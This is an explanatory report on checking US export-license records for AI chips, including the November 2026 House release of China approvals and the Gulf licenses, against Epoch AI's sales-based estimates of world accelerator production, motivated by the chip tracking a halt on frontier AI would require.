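# Checking US AI chip export licenses against estimates of world chip production

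## AI chips, export licenses and the idea of a cross-check

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for training or running AI models in data centers. The United States restricts their export, and some foreign sales require a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. BIS therefore has data on the buyer, model, quantity and value of some of the chips that leave American control. As far as researchers know, no such register exists for the whole world, so outside analysts estimate the world total from chip makers' sales, factory output and customs data. Comparing the two counts shows roughly how much of the world's supply the licenses account for, and each count provides some check on the other. The comparison interests people who want governments to be able to limit or halt the training of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models,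 because a halt would require finding the chips.

### What goes into an AI chip

Training an AI model takes a huge amount of arithmetic, and accelerators are chips that do many multiplications and additions at once. The best-known include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Most companies that design these chips do not make them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from a research group that publishes data on AI hardware, describes a supply chain in which a few firms make nearly everything important.

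The computing die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. It prints many copies of the die on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts them out. Wafers are typically 300 millimeters across, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Some copies of the die are faulty, and the share that work is called the yield. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the dies for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. It relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

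High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in stacks next to the die and supplies it with data. It is the chip's most expensive component, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Advanced packaging then joins the dies and memory stacks into one working unit. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), no current alternative has comparable scale or yield.

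A leading accelerator needs all three inputs, so a shortage of any one limits how many can be made. Packaging and memory are better gauges of accelerator production than wafers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used nearly all of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only a small part of its most advanced wafers, which TSMC also uses for phone processors and other chips. Counts must also allow for the delay between production and sale. A foundry makes the die about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before, so one quarter's factory output is sold in a later quarter.

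After US controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, the company developed its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain, so a count based on TSMC alone would miss some of them.

### What an export license is

The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses* defines an export license as a government document that permits a specific export transaction. About 95 percent of the items the United States exports don't need one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), whether an item needs a license depends on its technical characteristics, the country it is going to, who will receive it and what they will use it for. The same chip may therefore need a license for one country but not for another. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *About Licensing* also describes license exceptions, which allow exporters to ship an item that would otherwise need a license,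 under stated conditions.

The US has often changed its export rules for AI chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS put controls on advanced computing chips in 2022, and Nvidia responded with versions for China that fell just below the limits. In 2023 BIS revised the test to include total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. A January 2025 rule would have set up a licensing framework for most of the world, but the Trump administration rescinded it the same year. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, began to require a license in the spring of 2025 and was approved for sale that August. The number of licensed chips can therefore jump from one year to the next because of a rule change alone, even if the underlying trade stays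 the same.

Licenses cover only part of the world's chips, mostly for reasons other than evasion. A chip that goes into a data center in the United States is not an American export, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows that most of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there. Some exports need no license or qualify for an exception. Huawei's chips have no American exporter to apply for a license, and smugglers do not apply for one. An exporter might also ship less than its license allows, so even the released license records are not a list of deliveries.

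### Why a halt would need a count

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines a halt as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, lasting until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. It also argues for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for halting on demand, which governments would build before anyone decided to use it.

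Most detailed proposals for such machinery rely on controlling chips. Software is hard to control because anyone who holds a trained model can copy it, and the copy fits on ordinary storage. But training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 expensive, specialized accelerators. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) notes that authorities would have to know where that hardware is to inspect it or shut it down. The strictest proposals cover even very small installations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into a monitored facility.

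Inspectors could follow new chips out of a few factories, so these are easier to track than chips already sold. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, noted that millions of chips already existed and that they knew of no central tracking of them.

Governments can use satellites to look for facilities that house AI chips, but smaller ones are harder to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably identify a facility drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because it needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the facilities.

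Finding clusters too small for satellites to see depends heavily on human sources and paperwork, and a production total is valuable here. Inspectors can subtract the chips they have found from the number the factories made to see how many could be elsewhere. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors and comparing them with the clusters that owners declare. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine a "census" of existing chips, drawn from manufacturers' records and government registries. They expect high coverage, partly because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips and already keep records under export-control rules, but not perfect coverage, because a government may be able to pressure companies to falsify their reports. Al Ramiah and colleagues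 (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a standing registry to which chip makers would report production volumes and sales. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares tracking each chip from fabrication to destruction to the way governments account for nuclear material. Without such a registry, inspectors have to use license records and outside estimates instead.

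They are an imperfect substitute, because knowing who bought a chip does not establish which building it is in. Tracking a high percentage of chips can also give false reassurance. Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that the absolute number of untracked chips is what matters for a halt. Chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025. An inventory covering 99 percent of them would still miss 200,000, which may be more than a frontier training run needs.

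### The two sides of the account

One side of the comparison is a count of licensed chips. The other is the world stock, meaning all the chips that exist at a given date:

world stock = all chips made so far − all chips scrapped so far

A flow is the number of chips made, sold or licensed over a period, such as a quarter or a year. The coverage share is the number of licensed chips divided by a stated total. It varies a good deal with the total chosen, so it means little unless that total is named. Suppose a country starts the year with 100 chips, buys 60 more, scraps 4 and ends with 156. If 12 of the new chips came under license, that year's licenses cover 20 percent of the flow of 60 chips bought, but less than 8 percent of the stock of 156 chips held at the end of the year.

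The chips left after subtracting the licensed ones are mostly lawful: chips in American data centers, chips exported without needing a license, and chips made in China. Diverted chips, meaning those moved to a user or country that their sale did not authorize, do not fall neatly into a separate category, because a chip bought openly in one country and then smuggled into another may already be counted as an ordinary sale, and a chip exported under license can be diverted later.

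Scrapping is the least certain entry in the account, though for now it may matter little to the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, makes no deduction for retired chips because sales are growing so fast. The computing power sold each quarter has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, and at that steady rate the last two years of sales make up about 84 percent of everything ever sold (1 − 1/2.5²). Anyone planning a halt would want a stricter definition of "scrapped" than an accountant uses, because a chip that one data center retires may still work in another. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored facility.

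The account also needs a common unit, since chips differ widely in computing power. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 is about two-thirds of one (You, Somala and Edelman 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). A batch of 1 million TPUv7s and 1.5 million Trainium2s is therefore 2.5 million chips but about 3.3 million H100e.

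TPP, the measure in the export rules, usually gives much the same ratios between chips, because halving the number of bits tends to double the speed. Both measures use specifications, and real performance can differ. The specifications themselves are sometimes uncertain. Published speeds for variants of Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so even an exact count of those chips would leave their H100e total uncertain.

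### Bounds and estimates

Chip production can be given as an upper bound, which is the most that factories could have made, or as an estimate of what they probably made. Suppose that in one year the world's foundries made enough good dies for 10 million accelerators, memory companies made enough HBM for 6 million, and packaging lines could finish 5 million. Then at most 5 million accelerators were made that year, even if sales figures imply more. The true number could well be lower, because lines stand idle and some packages fail. An estimate, typically a company's chip revenue divided by an average price, can be too high or too low.

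An estimate is easy to mistake for a bound, as Amazon's Trainium2 chip shows. You et al. set a lower bound of about 1.3 million chips at two campuses that serve the AI company Anthropic, based on satellite data and Amazon's statements. For an upper bound, they used an early 2025 projection by the bank Morgan Stanley, which calculated from TSMC's allocations of CoWoS wafers that 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s would be produced that year. Yet from all the evidence, they estimated that Amazon deployed about 2 million in 2025, and 2 to 3 million in total by the end of that year. If the 2 million figure is right, the upper bound was about 600,000 chips too low. Morgan Stanley had estimated how many chips a reported allocation would yield, whereas an upper bound would have to be based on the largest allocation Amazon could have obtained.

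The same difficulty affects the calculation that matters most for a halt, which is how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten started from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million chips in total and subtracted the 15.7 million that Epoch AI had traced to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were attributed to China, and they thought further work could trace much of the rest. That would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they offered as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. But if the estimated total is 5 percent too low, the subtraction misses another million chips. Most of Epoch AI's sales figures have a margin of error of about 1.5 times in either direction, though errors for different chips may partly cancel in the total. A firm upper bound on hidden chips therefore requires an upper bound on production.

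## What US license records count and what they leave out

BIS learns about a foreign sale of AI chips when someone applies for a license to make it. The paperwork that follows is detailed, but nearly all of it is confidential. The largest public piece is a set of tables on chips for China that a US House committee released in November 2026. The tables record licenses to sell chips that the exporters had not yet shipped as of the tables' date.

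### From application to end-use check

Selling an Nvidia H200 to a Chinese company leaves more records than most exports, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached extra conditions to such sales in January 2026. Until then, BIS had in effect presumed it would refuse them. It agreed to consider applications case by case for users in China or Macau if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (BIS, 2026). The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

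The exporter first files an application listing the buyer, any intermediaries, the final user, the chip model, the quantity and the value. The certifications on the form have the force of regulation under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*, the chapter of the export regulations on applications. An application for AI chips must also include a purchase order or an equivalent contract, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces customs regulations. The order can be contingent on approval, so a buyer can sign one before knowing whether it can get the chips.

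The January rule also requires the exporter to state how many units of the same chip it has shipped to the United States for use there, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. BIS needs that number to cap exports at 50 percent of the US volume. The exporter must also list anyone who will use the chips over the internet and is in, or has a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. BIS therefore learns about these users as well as the chips' owners.

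The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then decides together with other agencies. Its average processing time in 2025 was 62 days across all kinds of goods, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. The decision adds conditions and an approved quantity to the file, and that quantity can be well below the one requested.

Shipping creates another set of records. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, and a chip made abroad must enter the United States, at a 25 percent duty, before the exporter can send it to China under one of these licenses. Under the January rule, an independent laboratory must check every shipment to confirm that the chips match the application. The exporter then files an electronic declaration with the US government that gives the quantity, value and license number. This declaration is the closest thing to a US delivery record, and it is also confidential.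 *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese government has been approving H200 imports case by case, so it may have its own records.

BIS can also carry out end-use checks, which are visits made either before the license decision or shipment (pre-license checks) or afterwards (post-shipment verifications). In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, of which 54 were pre-license checks and 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of the checks.

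The 1,786 post-shipment visits BIS made in fiscal 2025 covered all controlled goods, from aircraft parts to chips, and the annual report gives no separate number for chips. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, so it made roughly six visits for every 100 applications. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the two figures cover different 12-month periods, one license can lead to many shipments, and officers can also check exports that needed no license. None of the visits concerned H200s sold to China under the January rule, because fiscal 2025 ended months before the rule existed.

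The visit is the most valuable step for finding chips because it is the only time an American official can see them at an address, but it establishes only where they were that day. Everything else in the file comes from companies' own statements or was recorded when the chips crossed a border.

### Where AI chips need a license

To set out which destinations need a license, BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, among them Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, sets out the position from November 19, 2026:

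| Destination or use | License for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and Macau | Generally required |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand | Required, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, in which case the exporter must report the transaction |
| A data center anywhere that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau | Required if the exporter knows of that use |
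| Most other destinations, including Japan and most of Western Europe | Generally not required |

BIS added the five countries in the second row to the list because buyers there might divert chips. Before November 19, a chip could be shipped to a data center in Malaysia without any license record. Now the shipment will require either a license application or, if an American company owns the data center, a report from the exporter. Licensed exports to Southeast Asia are therefore likely to rise in 2027 even if trade does not increase. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and could still revise the rule.

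A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one in another country, but the data center provision requires a license for this above a threshold of 12 million TPP. The rule adds together data centers that run as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work between them. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten thought satellites could reliably identify data centers only at a much larger size, about 10,000. License files could therefore reveal some foreign data centers that imagery would miss, provided that the exporters know about the Chinese customers and apply.

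These licenses will be awkward to add to the others. The rule also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has, such as by taking on Chinese customers after delivery. Data centers that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Such a license covers existing chips, while an ordinary export license covers chips about to move, so adding the two would mix a stock with a flow. It could also count a chip twice if BIS had licensed its original export.

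### The November 2026 release

BIS normally keeps license applications confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to give licensing information to the chair or senior minority member of the relevant committee on request. The Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks explained this requirement when Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren requested information about chips for China. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used powers under the same act to publish some licensing information. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history. The committee reported that 3.4 million chips were requested and more than 879,000 were approved.

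J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports figures from a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved 21 applications covering 879,868 chips for companies in China, all Nvidia H200s or AMD MI325Xs. Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips, so BIS had approved about 26 percent of the requested quantity by May 11. The totals alone do not show how much of the rest BIS had refused and how much it was still considering.

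EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) listed the main buyers:

| Buyer | Chip designer | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| Tencent | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Nvidia | 43,000 |
| BYD | Nvidia | 4,000 |
| Beijing Zitiao (owned by ByteDance) | AMD | 75,000 |
| Oriental Power Holdings (owned by Tencent) | AMD | 75,000 |
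| DiDi | AMD | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | AMD | 75,000 |
| All other buyers | Nvidia or AMD | 307,868 |
| Total | | 879,868 |

The named buyers account for 272,000 Nvidia chips and 300,000 AMD chips. Depending on who was to supply the other 307,868, Nvidia's approvals came to between 272,000 and about 580,000, and AMD's to between 300,000 and about 608,000. AMD's share is surprisingly large for a company that sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. It also affects the total computing power, because an MI325X counts as about 1.3 H100e, while an H200 counts as one, since it has the H100's arithmetic speed with more memory. The 879,868 chips are equivalent to between about 980,000 and 1.08 million H100e.

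Seven of the nine named approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips, which looks more like a ceiling for each pair of supplier and buyer than seven companies with the same needs. ByteDance and Tencent each reached 150,000 by combining an Nvidia approval with an AMD approval for a subsidiary. An analyst counting by company name would miss this without knowing who owned Beijing Zitiao and Oriental Power Holdings.

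The committee emphasized who the buyers were. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. The committee also described some of the intermediaries on Nvidia's applications as possible fronts for smuggling. Having intermediaries named in the applications helps with counting, because customs data may show a chip going to a distributor when the license file also identifies the intended user.

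### From approvals to deliveries

BIS marked the approved licenses "Approved, not shipped". That marking was six months old when the committee released the tables in November, so it describes the position in May. It is consistent with a Reuters report from May that the United States had cleared about 10 companies to buy H200s and that none had received any. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), which carries Reuters' later story on the release, cites that report.

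Small deliveries began soon afterwards. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's BIS, told the House committee that "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents have taken place". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) also quotes him calling the quantity trivial. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August.

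Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on a November 17 earnings call that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She also said Nvidia was no longer shipping these products and had left them out of its sales forecast, but she didn't explain why or for how long. After the committee's release two days later, Nvidia repeated that "despite receiving some licenses, we have since stopped shipping H200s to China". AMD said only that it complied with export law, which doesn't show what happened to its approvals.

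Kress gave no number of chips, but at $24,000 to $40,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 60,000 to 100,000 H200s. Scher and colleagues' figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s implies a price of about $31,000, which would give 77,000. That is more than "trivial", so Kessler's description was out of date by the autumn. Nvidia had approvals for at least 272,000 chips by May, so even at the low end of the price range, about 170,000 of them had not shipped when the company stopped.

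A US export license is generally valid for four years, though BIS can set a different term. Unless BIS suspends or revokes the licenses Nvidia already holds, the company could in principle resume shipments under them. Chips approved in early 2026 could then appear in the sales figures for 2027 or later. A researcher who compared the 2026 approvals with the 2026 production estimates would count some of those chips in the wrong year and might include others that never ship.

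Requests are an even weaker guide. Nvidia applied on December 19, 2025 to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent, about 13 percent of all chips requested in the period, but the approved tables show 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent. The requested total can count the same demand twice if an exporter files a smaller application after a large one stalls, if two suppliers apply to fill one buyer's order, or if Nvidia and AMD both apply to supply a company that intends to buy from only one. Buyers also risk little by asking for more than they expect to get, since purchase orders can depend on approval. The 3.4 million figure is best treated as an upper limit on what these companies wanted during those months, and perhaps a very loose one.

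Approvals can also count the same chip twice. A company that moves a chip from one restricted country to another may need a second license, which would put the chip in two files. Some chips approved for Chinese companies may also never enter China. James reported in August that most of each company's licensed allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. The tables put ByteDance and Tencent above that number once their subsidiaries are included, so the reported allowance may have applied only to Nvidia's chips or may have been wrong. Either way, chips approved for a Chinese company are not necessarily in China, and a halt would depend on which chips are located there.

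License values are less reliable than license quantities. The exporter estimates the value when it applies, perhaps years before the last shipment, and prices can change. To allow for this, the export regulations let the total value of shipments exceed the stated value by up to 25 percent when a license is written as a number of units, but the exporter may not ship more than that number. The unit count is therefore a firm ceiling on lawful deliveries under each license, while dividing the stated value by a market price gives only an estimate.

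Approvals are easily confused with deliveries in public debate. In Reuters' story on the release, Chris McGuire, a former US official, criticized the government, saying that over 30 percent of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to Chinese military companies. That figure is those companies' share of approvals. Nobody has published a breakdown of deliveries by buyer, so their share of deliveries could be higher or lower.

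### Licenses for the Gulf states

Public figures for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia come from announcements, because no committee has released the BIS files. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one. The same month, Microsoft disclosed that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in its own data centers in the Emirates under earlier licenses. It said licenses approved in September 2025 allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, in the form of GB300s.

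None of these numbers is a plain count of chips. Microsoft's 81,900 A100-equivalents come to about 26,000 H100e, because the A100, which dates from 2020, has a little under a third of an H100's TPP. The number of physical chips would be smaller for the GB300 part, because one GB300 has the computing power of many A100s. The Commerce Department's figure is ambiguous because "GB300" is Nvidia's name for a module with two AI accelerators, but people also use it for a single accelerator. If it means a single accelerator, 35,000 GB300s are worth about 80,000 to 90,000 H100e. If it means the module, they are worth about twice that. G42 and Humain together could therefore have permission for anywhere from about 160,000 to 350,000 H100e.

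As with the Chinese licenses, these figures are upper limits. The Commerce Department announced the most that each company could receive, and Microsoft reported a completed total only for the first 21,500. The BIS annual report describes US agreements with both governments on advanced chips but gives no quantities.

### What BIS publishes each year

BIS's annual report to Congress counts license applications and enforcement actions, not goods. The roughly 30,500 applications it counts cover everything BIS controls, including firearms and chemicals. The report doesn't include how many applications were for AI chips, how many chips those applications covered, or how many of those chips left the country.

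The number of licenses would be a poor measure of the number of chips even if BIS broke it down by product. The 21 approvals in the House tables averaged about 42,000 chips each, but one was for 4,000 and several were for 75,000. BIS reported that it granted 16 new licenses to companies on its Entity List, a list of restricted parties, between April and December 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the previous administration. These counts don't show how far the quantity of goods fell, because a single license can cover one machine or a year's supply.

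BIS has the data for a better series. It has the approved quantities, and the "not shipped" marking suggests it can match licenses to export declarations. A quarterly table of chips approved and shipped, by model and destination, would remove most of the guesswork about licensed deliveries without naming any buyer. For now, the public has six months of data for one country and a few announcements for two others.

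### Sales that leave no license record

Even a complete set of BIS files would leave out sales inside the United States, license-free exports and Huawei's chips. Under the January rule, exporters must report the US sales volume of any chip they apply to sell to China, so BIS learns about domestic sales of those models only. Nvidia has no reason to include its newer Blackwell chips in an application, since it cannot sell them to China directly.

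License records leave out sales made before BIS extended its controls to the chip or country involved. For example, there is no application, approval or license number for the H20s that reached China before the spring of 2025.

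## Estimating the total from chip sales

Chip designers report their revenue every quarter, including revenue from sales that need no export license. Dividing that revenue by the price of a chip gives an estimate of how many chips they sold. Epoch AI uses this method for most of the chips in its AI Chip Sales database. It estimates that designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. At the growth rates it has measured since then, the total had roughly doubled by the autumn of 2026.

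### One Nvidia quarter, step by step

Nvidia divides its data center revenue into Compute, which includes its AI chips, and Networking, which covers the equipment that connects them. Epoch AI starts from the Compute figure. Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI converts between them by assuming that sales run at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. July to September 2025, for example, contains 27 days of a fiscal quarter in which Nvidia reported $33.8 billion of Compute revenue and 65 days of one in which it reported $43.0 billion. Both fiscal quarters lasted 91 days, so Compute revenue for July to September comes to about $40.7 billion.

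Between 1 and 5 percent of Compute revenue comes from software and cloud services. Taking off 3 percent leaves about $39.5 billion. The next step is to split this among chip models. Nvidia doesn't publish a regular breakdown, but its executives discuss the mix on earnings calls. In late 2025, for instance, they put the B300 at about two-thirds of revenue from the Blackwell generation. Dividing each model's revenue by its price gives a number of chips, and multiplying by the chip's speed relative to an H100 gives H100e. The rounded figures below come from Epoch AI's data as of January 2026:

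| Chip | Revenue (billions) | Price | Chips sold | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3 | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $12.8 | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 877,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1 | 127,000 |
| H20 | $0.2 | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | 3,000 |
| Total | $39.5 | | 1,032,000 | | 2,373,000 |

Prices are the weakest input, because Nvidia doesn't publish them and reported prices for an H100 have ranged from about $20,000 to $40,000. The range is wide partly because Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers, whose prices include other components.

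Epoch AI therefore gives each uncertain input a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for every input, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90 percent of results form the interval. For the B300 in this quarter, the interval runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips. Dividing $23.3 billion by the two ends of the assumed price range, $49,000 and $38,000, gives 475,000 to 612,000 chips, so uncertainty about the price accounts for most of the interval's width.

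Estimates for AMD are rougher because the company reports AI chips and server processors together. They rest mainly on AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI assumes a price of $10,000 to $20,000 for the MI325X, so the same revenue could mean twice as many chips at the low price as at the high one. Its central estimates add up to about 79,000 MI325Xs sold worldwide in the first nine months of 2025, when demand for the chip was weak. BIS has approved at least 300,000 for export to China, nearly four times the estimated worldwide sales for those nine months.

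### Comparing the estimates with other counts

In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period. Its total is about 2 percent below Nvidia's in number of chips but about 7 percent below in computing power, because it includes fewer Blackwells, which are faster.

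The Hopper match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nvidia's disclosure was partly an input to the estimate. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made its Nvidia prices too high. The corrected model gave a higher Hopper count than Nvidia said it had shipped, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which lowered the count. Blackwell is a better test, and there the estimate was about 15 percent below Nvidia's figure of 3 million. Even the top ends of all the quarterly Blackwell intervals add up to only 2.97 million, so those intervals were too narrow if Huang's round number was accurate.

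Huang gave a figure of 6 million Blackwell "GPUs", but he was counting each of the two computing dies in a package separately, so an analyst who read it as the number of packages would have doubled the count.

Analysts cited by Reuters estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for that year add up to about 963,000. The two estimates are close but not independent, because Epoch AI used the same report when it chose its H20 price.

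### Google's TPUs

Until 2026, Google was the only direct buyer of its TPUs. It uses some itself and rents others to customers, so there was no TPU sales revenue from which to estimate the number of chips. But Google pays Broadcom to handle the physical design and order the chips from TSMC, and Broadcom reports its AI semiconductor revenue.

That revenue was about $20 billion in Broadcom's 2025 fiscal year. Broadcom said that custom accelerators made up about 65 percent of it in one quarter. The same share of the full year would be $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of that to Google. The price per chip also has to be estimated. Epoch AI adds the costs of the die, memory, packaging and other parts, then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, which it puts at around 60 percent. At that margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. A TPUv7 costs Broadcom about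 $4,600 to $5,500, and Epoch AI's central estimate of the price to Google is $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50 percent more chips for the same revenue.

The estimate depends even more on the split between chip generations. At Epoch AI's prices, $12 billion would buy about 4.4 million of the older TPUv5e, with the computing power of 0.9 million H100e, or 2.9 million of the newer TPUv6e, with the computing power of 2.7 million H100e. In January 2026, after talking to industry experts, Epoch AI concluded that Google had switched to new generations faster than Epoch AI had assumed. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5 percent, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36 percent.

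Broadcom's AI revenue has since grown to $16.7 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, more than three times the figure a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has also started shipping chips to OpenAI. Google's share is becoming harder to isolate because an analyst now has to subtract another large customer.

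### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon rents out its Trainium chips and uses some itself. It owns the team that designs them and pays its outside design partners much less than Google pays Broadcom, so supplier revenue is a poor guide to the number of chips. Epoch AI first used data centers instead to estimate the 2 to 3 million Trainium2s described earlier.

In February 2026 Amazon said that more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", and in March Epoch AI cut its central estimate from 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Epoch now estimates that about 1.1 million were delivered in 2025, so Morgan Stanley's forecast of 1.1 to 1.4 million, based on packaging orders, was not too low.

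Epoch AI had made two errors that both raised its estimate of Trainium2 production. It had estimated that the two large Amazon campuses had 1.3 million chips, when they probably had about 1 million at the end of 2025. It had also assumed that the chips at these campuses were about half of all Trainium2s, when they were closer to 70 percent. Correcting the errors removed 1.1 million chips from the world total, more than the 879,868 that BIS had approved for China by May. Amazon's figure is still slightly ambiguous, because "landed" could mean delivered or already running.

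### The world total and how fast it is growing

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e when the database was first released in January 2026. At that point, Nvidia's figures ended in late October 2025 and Broadcom's in early November. The estimates in a copy from later in January add up to about 18 million, including roughly 0.8 million from the TPU revision. The Trainium correction then removed about 0.7 million, and sales from the last weeks of 2025 brought the total to about 20 million H100e. The number of physical chips happened to be about 20 million too, because the many chips slower than an H100 roughly balanced the faster ones.

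The total has a smaller margin of error than most of the individual figures, partly because Nvidia's figures are more certain than the rest. Nvidia and Google together account for more than 80 percent of the computing power. Adding up the low ends of their intervals gives a total 18 percent below the central estimate, and adding up the high ends gives a total 21 percent above it. If the other designers' errors are similar, the range for the end of 2025 is about 16 to 24 million H100e. The total would be near either end only if nearly all the errors ran in the same direction, so the range is wide in that respect. But it doesn't account for a wrong assumption like the one that inflated the Trainium count, or for designers missing from the database.

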